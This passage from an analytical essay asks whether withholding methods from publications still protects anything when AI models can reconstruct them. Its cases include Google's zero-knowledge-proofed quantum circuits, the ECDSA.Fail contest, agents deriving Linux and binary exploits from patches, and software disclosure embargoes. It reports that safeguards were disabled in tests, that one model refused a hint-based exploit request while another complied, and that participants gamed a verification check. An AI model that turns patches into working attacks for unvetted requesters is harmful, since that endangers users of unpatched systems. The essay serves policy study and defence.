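| Title and abstract | 3.03 | 0.36 | 3.52 | 0.53 |
| Title, abstract and methods | 2.62 | 0.16 | 3.06 | 0.26 |

For DeepSeek, the whole text provided 1.03 bits of information, which is like narrowing about 13 equally likely groups to about six. More than half of the gain came from the abstract, which a redacted paper would normally keep. For gpt-oss, almost all of the gain came from the methods section.

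When Lin and Sie grouped the attempts by overall structure instead, the methods section did not reduce either model's entropy. They call the remaining spread an "entropy floor". It may exist because many different programs can do the same job, but it may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. When they told the models about one important step that the text had omitted, some attempts included the step, yet the entropy barely changed. Redactions usually remove this kind of step, so the measure in its present form would be a poor way to test a redaction.

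A second experiment is more useful for judging redaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet wrote runnable programs from the same three versions of the text, with some human debugging. Given only the title, all three chose generic methods that failed. With the abstract, they found the central idea, but their programs could produce physically impossible spectra. With the methods section, all three programs estimated the spectrum reasonably well.

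All three models also made their margins of error too narrow because they treated several linked uncertainties as independent. The original method linked them with a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool for describing how uncertain quantities vary together, but the methods section did not mention it. The omission was accidental, and the authors corrected it before publication. Until then, it had much the same effect as a successful redaction, since three capable models had the rest of the method and none supplied the missing step. However, the experiment tested only inference. The models were not told that anything was missing, and they could not compare their margins of error with real spectra, which could have revealed the mistake.

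Lin and Sie suggest that authors ask several models to reconstruct a method before submitting a paper, to find out what the paper fails to explain. The same test could show whether models can reconstruct a step that was deliberately removed, though a failure would show only that those models couldn't do it on that day.

### What makes a gap recoverable

Models can most easily infer steps that follow standard practice. The three models in Lin and Sie's experiment used different standard algorithms for one part of the program, each of which worked, but none produced the copula. Authors are also most likely to consider standard steps harmless to mention, so redacting only routine technique will often inconvenience honest readers without stopping anyone who has a model.

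Each choice a paper leaves open multiplies the number of possible analyses. Wang and colleagues' three open choices produced 12 analyses, and six choices with three options each would produce 729. An average run in Salunkhe and colleagues' experiment cost about $12, so trying all 12 analyses would cost about $150 and trying all 729 about $8,900. Neither cost would stop a determined reader. The longer list would be harder to narrow down, though, because with a check as loose as the one in the astronomy case, about 50 wrong analyses could match by chance.

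To reconstruct a missing step, a reader needs a check that is easy to run and hard for a wrong answer to pass. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MirrorCode, a 2026 test in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. The agents can query a working copy of the original as often as they like, so they can test each part as they write it. A paper that publishes many intermediate results lets readers check their reconstruction in a similar way. If a paper omits its method but keeps a detailed table of results, the method may be easier to recover than the authors expect.

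A model also has to notice that a step is missing before it can reconstruct it. Wang and colleagues' agents overlooked the distance correction because nothing in the text marked it as important. If a paper states which step it has withheld, the model no longer has to find the gap. Hiding the omission would avoid this, but it would also mislead scientists who try to check the work.

All of these experiments took place on computers, where the agent starts with clean data, a failed run costs a few dollars, and every attempt begins under the same conditions. In a laboratory, one person would need 14 years to make 729 attempts in sequence if each took a week. A failure could also come from a wrong step, a bad batch of material or an unsteady hand, and the reader might not know which. Evidence on laboratory protocols has to come from laboratories, because a high *r* on a computer does not show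 how large *p* is at the bench.

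## Announcing a result while withholding the method

In the replication experiments, models filled gaps that nobody was trying to protect. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum-computing group, deliberately withheld the design of the main component of a new attack on a widely used kind of cryptography. It published the computing resources the attack would need and a proof that it had the design. About two months later, an outside expert published an equivalent design.

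### What Google published

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Ordinary computers cannot break it in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has such a machine. Bischoff, in the *Scientific American* article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, puts the record in July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected units such a machine would calculate with. Post-quantum cryptography, which resists these attacks, already exists, but switching to it takes years. The urgency of the switch depends partly on how large a quantum computer the attack needs.

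Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) lowered that estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They reported two circuits, or designs for quantum calculations. One needs up to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes, and the other up to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. A fast machine that had done some of the work in advance could break a key in about nine minutes.

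Researchers in this field normally publish their circuits so others can check the resources they require. Google's team did so for its attacks on RSA, another common system, but this time it published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program produced it. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't learn from it whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

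In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit for the most resource-intensive repeated step of the attack. The program tested the circuit by running it on 9,024 random inputs, checking the answers, and counting the qubits and Toffoli gates. The proof showed that the circuit had passed within stated limits. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose easy ones.

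A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁹. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so someone trying to cheat could keep making trivial changes until a version passed. Such rare errors matter less because the attack still works if the circuit is right on most inputs.

The proof hides the circuit, but the public statement it proves reveals that the circuit exists, what it computes and roughly what resources it needs. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement also revealed two general features of their approach, though they thought neither would surprise a specialist. Google also published the testing program so that outsiders could check the proof. Anyone trying to reproduce the result therefore had a target and a way to tell when they had reached it, although a specialist could probably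 have written a similar test.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how the decision came about. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, had found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual. Others objected that if powerful quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies might not switch to new cryptography in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thought such an early arrival unlikely but gave it more than a 10% chance. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he says he needed little persuading.

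Babbush and colleagues argued that keeping the attack's resource requirements secret as well would have been risky, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off preparing for it. But a bare estimate from Google might have looked unscientific, and an unsupported claim could itself do damage because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The proof let outsiders verify the numbers.

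The team compared its approach to the usual practice with software flaws, where researchers keep the details private while someone prepares a fix. Those embargoes typically last a few months but can be longer for flaws that are hard to fix, like this one. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to follow Google's example.

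Like NSABB in the H5N1 dispute, Google assumed that publishing the result without the method would preserve most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. Redaction usually makes a claim hard for outsiders to check, but they could check Google's without seeing the method.

### A reconstruction from earlier papers

Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year. Gidney writes that secrets, like lies, are "contagious", because keeping one means keeping others. Quantum circuits for different purposes share many components, so an improvement to one often improves another. Some months before the announcement, the team had published a paper on a different algorithm, and it explained a technique that also worked for this one.

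On June 1, 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, France, posted a preprint with complete circuits that needed similar resources. Gidney said Schrottenloher had read the team's earlier papers and "put two and two together". The details differed from Google's, but the key ideas were the same.

Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, sets out the costs of the repeated step.

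| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

The first public reconstruction was credited to a human expert, not to an AI model. Schrottenloher was unusually well placed to do it because he had recently worked with two colleagues on another version of the attack, which used very few qubits but about a thousand times as many gates. His success shows that a leading specialist could reconstruct the method, but not that a less skilled person with a model could have done so.

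Google's algorithm stayed secret for almost exactly two months by Gidney's count. The dates support this, since Google announced the result on March 31 and the preprint appeared on June 1. Bischoff writes that it stayed secret for "only a few days", perhaps confusing the preprint with an earlier incident. About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits exploited since-fixed bugs in Google's testing program to forge a proof of impossibly low resource requirements. The forgery did not reveal the circuits or undermine Google's scientific claims.

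### ECDSA.Fail and what its agents could read

On May 30, two days before Schrottenloher's preprint, the company Eigen Labs started a public contest called ECDSA.Fail. It invited anyone, with or without AI agents, to reduce the computing resources needed for the same repeated step. An automatic test modelled on Google's checked each submission. Eigen Labs published the successful ones, so every participant could build on them.

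The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates used. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 26, more than 100 participants and their agents had cut it by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion.

That figure compares the best entry with the contest's own starting circuit, which was much worse than Google's. Google's circuit scores 2.99 billion, so matching it would have meant a cut of 72%. The best entry scored half as much as Google's, but the contest set a slightly easier version of the problem. When Long and colleagues adapted the entry for the full attack, it scored 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's. That comparison is still approximate, because the projects counted resources and errors differently.

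The participants also learned to exploit the test. The best entry was wrong on 0.19% of a separate set of 100,000 inputs, and a circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests only about once in 34 million attempts. Participants could make changes that altered the test inputs but not the calculation, and keep the version that passed.

The contest would be stronger evidence of reconstruction if the agents had worked out Google's method themselves. They could read the team's earlier papers from the start, but Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent had independently applied the central idea to this problem. Submissions that used it appeared only after Schrottenloher published. Entries that kept the contest's original approach reduced the qubit count from 2,715 to about 2,000, while those that adopted the new one reached 1,168.

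The agents had only two days to find the idea before the preprint came out. Few people had joined by then, and nobody had built good tools for searching the literature, so the agents' failure is only weak evidence that they could not have found it. Their success after the preprint came out is not evidence that they could have found it on their own.

Most later work was refinement. Of 400 scored changes to the circuits, 244 mainly removed or narrowed operations that contributed little or nothing, and only two mainly replaced an underlying algorithm. People usually chose the direction, and agents did much of the building and testing. Participants picked their own tools and budgets, so we can't tell from the contest how much they would have achieved without AI.

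The agents sometimes contributed more. After July 26, a participant working with agents combined two earlier ideas into a substantially different design, which lowered the score to 1.26 billion. Schrottenloher matched Google in roughly the same way, by recombining published ideas, so agents might have matched Google too, given more time.

The resources required have continued to fall. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an October circuit for the repeated step that needs 893 qubits and stays within Google's published limit on gates.

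### Why the circuits' designer would now publish openly

On the day the preprint appeared, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and explained why he expected such proofs to fail in future, even when the authors' earlier papers do not reveal the method.

Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by 100. He called the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper. But publicity can't explain all the activity. Schrottenloher was already working on such attacks, and Trail of Bits mentions another team that must have started before Google's announcement, because its related preprint came out only days later.

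Knowing that a solution exists can also make it easier to find. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a circuit that needs far fewer resources exists, and that a year's search would have a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The search then has a 10% chance of success. A proof that the circuit exists raises this to 50%.

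The proof also changes how the researcher should react to failure. Without it, an unsuccessful year lowers the estimated chance that the circuit exists from 20% to about 11%, and giving up may be sensible. A researcher who has the proof still knows after that year that the circuit exists. Someone running AI agents benefits in the same way, because they know further attempts may be worth paying for.

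In Google's case the effect was probably smaller than in the example, since the resources needed for quantum attacks had been falling for a decade and specialists had reason to expect further reductions. The published numbers also let readers rule out approaches that needed too many resources. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits compared the numbers with older papers and identified an obstacle to matching them with one familiar type of circuit, but he did not work out how Google had done it.

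Gidney's remaining objection is that a proof puts whoever holds the secret at risk, because criminals and governments learn whom to threaten or bribe. He thought that once working code-breaking quantum computers existed, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to make their attacks use far fewer resources. Researchers who publish a redacted paper run the same risk, which they could avoid by publishing everything or saying nothing.

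### The case for having tried

These objections are good reasons to expect such a secret to be short-lived. They do not show that open publication would have been safer, since it would have given attackers the circuits immediately. Saying nothing would have avoided all three problems but left defenders relying on an estimate about 20 times too high.

Google's announcement immediately gave defenders the number they needed, with better evidence than a company's word. It was also a fairly safe way to try a new kind of disclosure, because without a machine that could run the circuits, nobody could use the reconstruction in an attack.

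Keeping the circuits secret achieved very little, because a two-month delay barely helps defenders who need years. Google, for example, plans to finish moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. Gidney calls the benefits of secrecy negligible and concludes, "We should just publish openly." Ivezic agrees and argues that security teams can plan with more confidence now that they can inspect working circuits.

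Other researchers may copy this approach for less public-spirited reasons. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that a company called WarpSpeed has announced an AI-designed circuit 2.5 times as efficient as Google's, also certified by a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets a company advertise a result while keeping the method a trade secret, whether or not the method is dangerous.

Trying the proof once was reasonable, but it looks weak as a general policy, at least when the method builds on the authors' own published work and defenders need much longer than a few months.

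### How the secret failed

The first condition for redaction to work is that readers cannot recover the withheld step. At least one expert reader could recover Google's, because of what its team had already published. Authors are better placed than anyone else to check whether their earlier papers reveal a withheld step, so if they test a redaction by asking a capable model to recover the method, they should give the model those papers too. Google's team didn't need this test because it already knew that its earlier papers revealed the method.

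The third condition, that the gap does not show readers where to look, also failed. The announcement identified the problem, the resources a solution required and the people who had solved it, whose other papers were the obvious place to start. Google could not easily have left any of this out. Defenders cannot use a resource estimate without knowing which attack it concerns, and they have little reason to believe it unless they know who made it or can check it. Nobody knows what Schrottenloher would have found without this information, so it is uncertain how much it helped him.

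The case leaves open whether an AI model could have made the same connection from the team's papers. An episode from the following month suggests that models can sometimes supply a central idea. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on July 23, a little over three hours apart. The teams worked separately, but both drew on the same talk and used the same AI model, which they credited with the key idea. Nobody was hiding that result, but if a group withholds a method it found by asking a widely available model, another group may get it by asking the same question.

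A more serious case followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

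Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Their announcement gives defenders a reason to hurry, but everyone else now also knows that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models can help find them. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. How long the methods stay secret may depend mostly on when someone else has a model good enough to find them.

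## Software flaws: when a patch or a hint is enough

Google's team modelled its secrecy about the quantum circuits on how security researchers handle ordinary software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software and waits for a fix before publishing the details. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreement to keep quiet in the meantime is called an embargo. Bressers (2026) explains in *Dear Open Source Developers* that the aim is to have a fix ready before attackers learn about the flaw. Red Hat, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, ends an embargo on an agreed date by publishing the fix and the details together. If the details leak earlier, it tells customers immediately.

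A fix protects only the people who install it. The patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation by a user, is often long. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Linux fixes take longer to reach users because each group that packages the system has to adapt them to its own version, which often takes dozens of days.

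During the patch gap, the fix itself partly discloses the flaw. Even if the maintainers leave the explanation out of their announcement, anyone can compare the software before and after the update and see where something was wrong. The comparison may not show how to exploit the flaw, but it shows an attacker where to look in systems that haven't been updated.

Patches could already reveal flaws to attackers before language models existed. The effort involved protected users, since working back from a fix to an attack often took a specialist days or weeks.

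### What agents can do with a description or a fix

In a 2024 experiment, Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known software flaws, with and without their public descriptions. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that the agent exploited 87% of the flaws (13) with the descriptions and 7% (one) without. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that an older OpenAI model, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. By these numbers, withholding the descriptions would have prevented 12 of the agent's 13 successes. But 15 flaws is a small sample, the model is now very old, and real attackers can often study the fix as well.

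Later researchers built systems for the same kind of task. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a team of agents that starts from a flaw's entry in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked it to trigger each flaw. It succeeded with 56, taking 19 minutes and costing $4 per flaw on average. Success meant making the system crash, which is a step towards an attack but not a complete one. The agent did almost as well on flaws fixed after its model's training data ended (52%) as on earlier ones (59%), so memory of the training data probably explains little of the result.

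Pu and colleagues also, in effect, tested redaction. Programmers attach a short message to each change they make, and most of the messages in this set acknowledged a problem without explaining how to trigger it. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the code, the agent's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. A repeat of the original test had given 52%, so chance could account for only part of the fall. Removing the messages prevented roughly 30% of the successes, a far smaller share than in 2024, because the agent could still read the fix.

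Even a small, cheap model can do some of this. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports a 58% success rate on a different set of flaws with GPT-4o-mini, at nine cents and 26 minutes per flaw. The median interval between when a fix appears and when the flaw is publicly announced is much longer than 26 minutes, so an attacker who watches for fixes can start before users hear that they need one.

Many companies release only compiled programs, which lack the names and comments that make source code readable. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled programs from before and after 100 old flaws were fixed. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, triggered 88 of the flaws and turned 20 into working attacks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, while Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. The researchers switched off the models'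 safeguards for these tests to find the limit of what the models could do.

Codex also tried 20 of the flaws without the fixed version. It triggered 11 of them, compared with 18 when it had the fix, and built two attacks instead of five. The fix clearly made the flaws easier to find. It may also have made them easier to exploit, but a difference of three attacks could be chance.

Wijayadi and colleagues then added written descriptions to the fixes for 50 flaws. Codex did slightly worse with the descriptions and Kimi slightly better. This suggests that once a fix is public, a strong AI reader gains little from the explanation that maintainers hold back. The result is consistent with the 2024 experiment, because the agent in that experiment had no fix to study.

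Working attacks remain much harder to produce than crashes. Codex had exploited 20 programs, but when the researchers rebuilt them with common protections switched on, it exploited only two.

### Why Project Zero stopped waiting after a patch

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, popularised the 90-day deadline for fixing them. From 2021 it gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix before it published the details. It dropped the extra 30 days on November 13, 2026.

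In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. She therefore calls zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of the time from patch to exploitation. If attackers can get the details of a flaw from its fix, withholding those details mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, compared versions of React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to help write a working attack. It took him half an hour. Zero delay between patch and exploit is too pessimistic as an average, since the best agent in Wijayadi and colleagues' test failed to exploit 80 of the 100 flaws. But it is still a sensible assumption for planning, because a vendor can't know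 in advance which flaws an attacker will exploit.

The 90-day wait before publication is also harder to justify, because attackers may find the same flaw before the vendor fixes it. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and other people have similar tools. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop, he learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

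A shorter embargo gives attackers less time to find the same flaw, but it helps only if the vendor finishes the fix before publication. Otherwise, publication reveals the flaw to some attackers who would not have found it. Silvanovich therefore still sees short-term value in delay, although she thinks that value is falling. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users while they were still speeding up their work. They also worried that teams would fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten the deadline in stages, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

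The deadline now runs from the date of the report, whether or not there is a fix. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 80, the old policy kept the details private until day 110, while the new one keeps them private only until day 90. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 10 gets another 80 days of secrecy unless it asks for earlier publication, which is odd if secrecy after a patch is worthless. Silvanovich wanted rules that both sides could automate, and a single date is easier to automate than a judgment about whether a flaw is really fixed.

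### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as the main reason, since when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a fix | 90 days, then 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, down from 90, for flaws reported from January 1, 2027 |
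| Wait after a patch before giving full details | None (previously 30 days) | 30 days (previously 45) |
| Does severity change the deadline? | No | Yes |

Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, while Project Zero no longer does. The experiments give each policy some support. Pu and colleagues' agent did worse without an explanation, so waiting may slow some attackers. But Codex gained nothing from descriptions when it already had the fix. Waiting probably protects most against people with weak models and little skill. It also keeps the details from defenders who want to check whether a fix works or build tools to detect attacks.

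The two organisations also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives vendors the least time for the worst flaws. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now ask people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start and to report only serious ones privately. They do this partly to save their own time.

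### Ten minutes after a public fix

Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw someone had found with Claude. He posted a proposed fix publicly for other programmers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were scanning public code for fixes and that embargoes no longer give developers extra time.

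This is only one case, and despite the striking timing, the requests may have had nothing to do with the fix. Attackers constantly scan the internet for familiar kinds of flaw, including this kind. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software attacks, shows decoy servers receiving attempts against flaws catalogued as long ago as 2017. If a website gets ten similar requests a day from routine scanning, the chance that at least one arrives in any given ten minutes is about 7%. With 100 a day, it is 50%. A count of matching requests from the previous week would help to show whether the fix had attracted these requests, as would logs from other servers that use the library.

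Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, brought the story to a wider audience but did not add a second measurement.

Madhavapeddy's other observation is better evidence that a hint can be enough, because routine scanning cannot explain it. Before he studied the proposed fix, he told an AI agent roughly what kind of problem to look for. Claude refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He knew which library to examine and what sort of mistake to expect, but anyone who overheard a rumour about the report might have known that too. This too was a single flaw, and a subtler one might have taken far longer.

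### The Linux embargo of May 2026

Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) describes an embargo that failed within hours in May 2026. On April 29 and 30, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws to the maintainers of the Linux kernel and submitted fixes to the mailing list where developers discuss its networking code. On May 7 he sent the details and a working attack, under an agreed five-day embargo, to a private list for the groups that package Linux for users. The same day, someone unconnected with Kim published the details of one flaw, along with an attack. Kim then published everything, with the packagers' agreement.

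The Decoder reports that none of the packagers had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed real attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the hurried fixes that followed.

The published accounts don't establish that this was a case of AI reconstruction. The Decoder attributes the leak to independent discovery. A similar Linux flaw, found with an hour-long AI scan, had become public about a week earlier and may have prompted people to look for others like it. Someone could also have worked backwards from Kim's fixes. These were the most useful clue, and they had been readable on an open mailing list for about a week when the embargo on the explanation and the attack began.

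### An average below zero

Madhavapeddy also cites Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days now, down from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the fix came out. Attackers who struck that early could not have worked out the flaw from the fix.

A few early attacks can pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their fixes come out, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its fix. The mean is minus seven days, even though users had ten days to update for nine of the ten flaws. If attackers discover more flaws themselves, the mean falls further, even if nobody has become faster at reading patches.

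VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that, of the flaws the security firm newly listed as exploited in 2025, about 29% were exploited on or before the day they entered the CVE list. It uses that day as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. But a fix may already be public by then, so some of these early attacks could have started from a patch.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws already under attack by the day of publication fell to 23% in the first half of 2026. Attackers still moved faster overall, as the median time from a flaw's entry in the CVE list to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a much faster pace in data from another firm, Rapid7, presumably because the two firms track different sets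 of flaws.

A better measure of reconstruction would cover only flaws with no earlier attacks and no published attack code, and would count time from the appearance of the fix. Some individual cases come close to meeting these conditions. Madhavapeddy mentions a flaw in a programming tool that someone tried to exploit nine hours after the public warning, when no attack code was available. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy servers within 24 hours of the flaws' entry in the CVE list. These cases show that attackers can act very quickly, but not whether they used AI or how they worked out the attacks.

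### The case for keeping embargoes

Fox (2026) of Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. Once someone finds a flaw, experts still have to confirm it, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software, and they need to trust one another to work together.

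An embargo can also help people other than the maintainers. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, the security practitioner who writes as Space Rogue (2026) says his company, Semgrep, used a day's notice of a serious flaw to prepare protections for its customers. Other security firms then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its fix. He blames their wish for publicity, which was a problem long before AI.

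Some experimental evidence supports keeping flaws secret until a patch is released. Codex triggered 18 of 20 flaws when it had the fixed program to compare, and 11 when it did not. An embargo therefore still makes attackers' work harder, but it protects less because they can find some flaws on their own.

Embargoes make flaws harder for maintainers to fix. Bressers points out that maintainers cannot use their public code, automatic tests or volunteer reviewers for a secret fix, and that many of them are unpaid. Flaws have also become easier to find but not easier to fix. Garrity reports that of 1,611 AI-discovered flaws with a 90-day deadline, only 27 had a released patch by July 21, 2026. Bressers thinks more projects should follow curl and handle minor flaws in public, though he calls his predictions about the results speculation.

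Attackers also ignore most flaws. VulnCheck tracks the ratio of flaws newly known to be exploited to flaws newly published. By Garrity's count, this ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, about 200 flaws were under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. If AI had made every published flaw an immediate target, that number should have risen sharply.

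The 1.4% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in November, when the year's total of published flaws passed 100,000. That would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 884 in all of 2025. Evidence of attacks can also take months to appear. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share, because the number of published flaws has grown partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to add them to the list.

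The low share of flaws that are exploited suggests that much of the work of keeping flaws secret is spent on ones few attackers would bother with. That supports curl's approach, as long as maintainers can tell which flaws those are. The low share doesn't show that embargoes work, because nobody knows how many flaws attackers would have exploited without them.

### Why biology is different

Redaction is probably less likely to work in software than in any other field, mainly because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Attackers can see any patch that users can install. A vaccine, by contrast, can protect people without showing anyone how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

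Attackers also usually have a copy of the software, so they can search it for flaws without reading any publication and test each guess in seconds. Once an attack works, they can immediately use it against every unpatched machine they can reach, whereas someone who reconstructs a laboratory method still has to carry it out.

A software fix can reach millions of users within days, and once they have installed it, the details of the flaw can do little harm. Secrecy may need to last only a few weeks, so maintainers can set a date for publishing everything. Biology rarely offers such a fix. The researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence could plan to release it once there was a treatment, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay hazardous for decades.

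Software in critical infrastructure falls in between. Operators may be unable to replace it quickly, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with a vendor that cannot fix a flaw within Anthropic's usual deadline.

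## Tacit knowledge and laboratory work: where a complete text is not enough

Even a complete laboratory method rarely contains everything a person needs to know to carry it out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the missing part tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

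When readers lack the tacit knowledge they need, their chance of success with the full text, *p*, stays low whatever the author redacts. An AI model could raise *p* by supplying know-how that papers leave out, but researchers disagree about how much a model can supply.

### Lasers that nobody built from the papers alone

The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge in science concerns lasers. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded using only written sources. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never made one work was not enough.

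Successful builders did not always know which features of their lasers mattered. Certain electrical leads had to be short, but a scientist who had copied a design with short leads might never have learned this, and so could not have warned anyone. Other omissions were deliberate. Some of the laboratories were rivals, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. The British groups were therefore hindered by both tacit knowledge and something close to redaction, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

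Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that weapons design depends on judgement that designers pass on by working together. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing weapons, the ability could disappear even if the documents survived, and anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

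Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes a biological case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but production took five years. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute worked beside them. Adapting the method to the new site took three years of experiments.

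The Soviet case is strong evidence that a complete text may not be enough, since the readers were professionals with samples and state support. But they were attempting industrial production, which is much harder than making something once in a small laboratory.

### Can a model put it into words?

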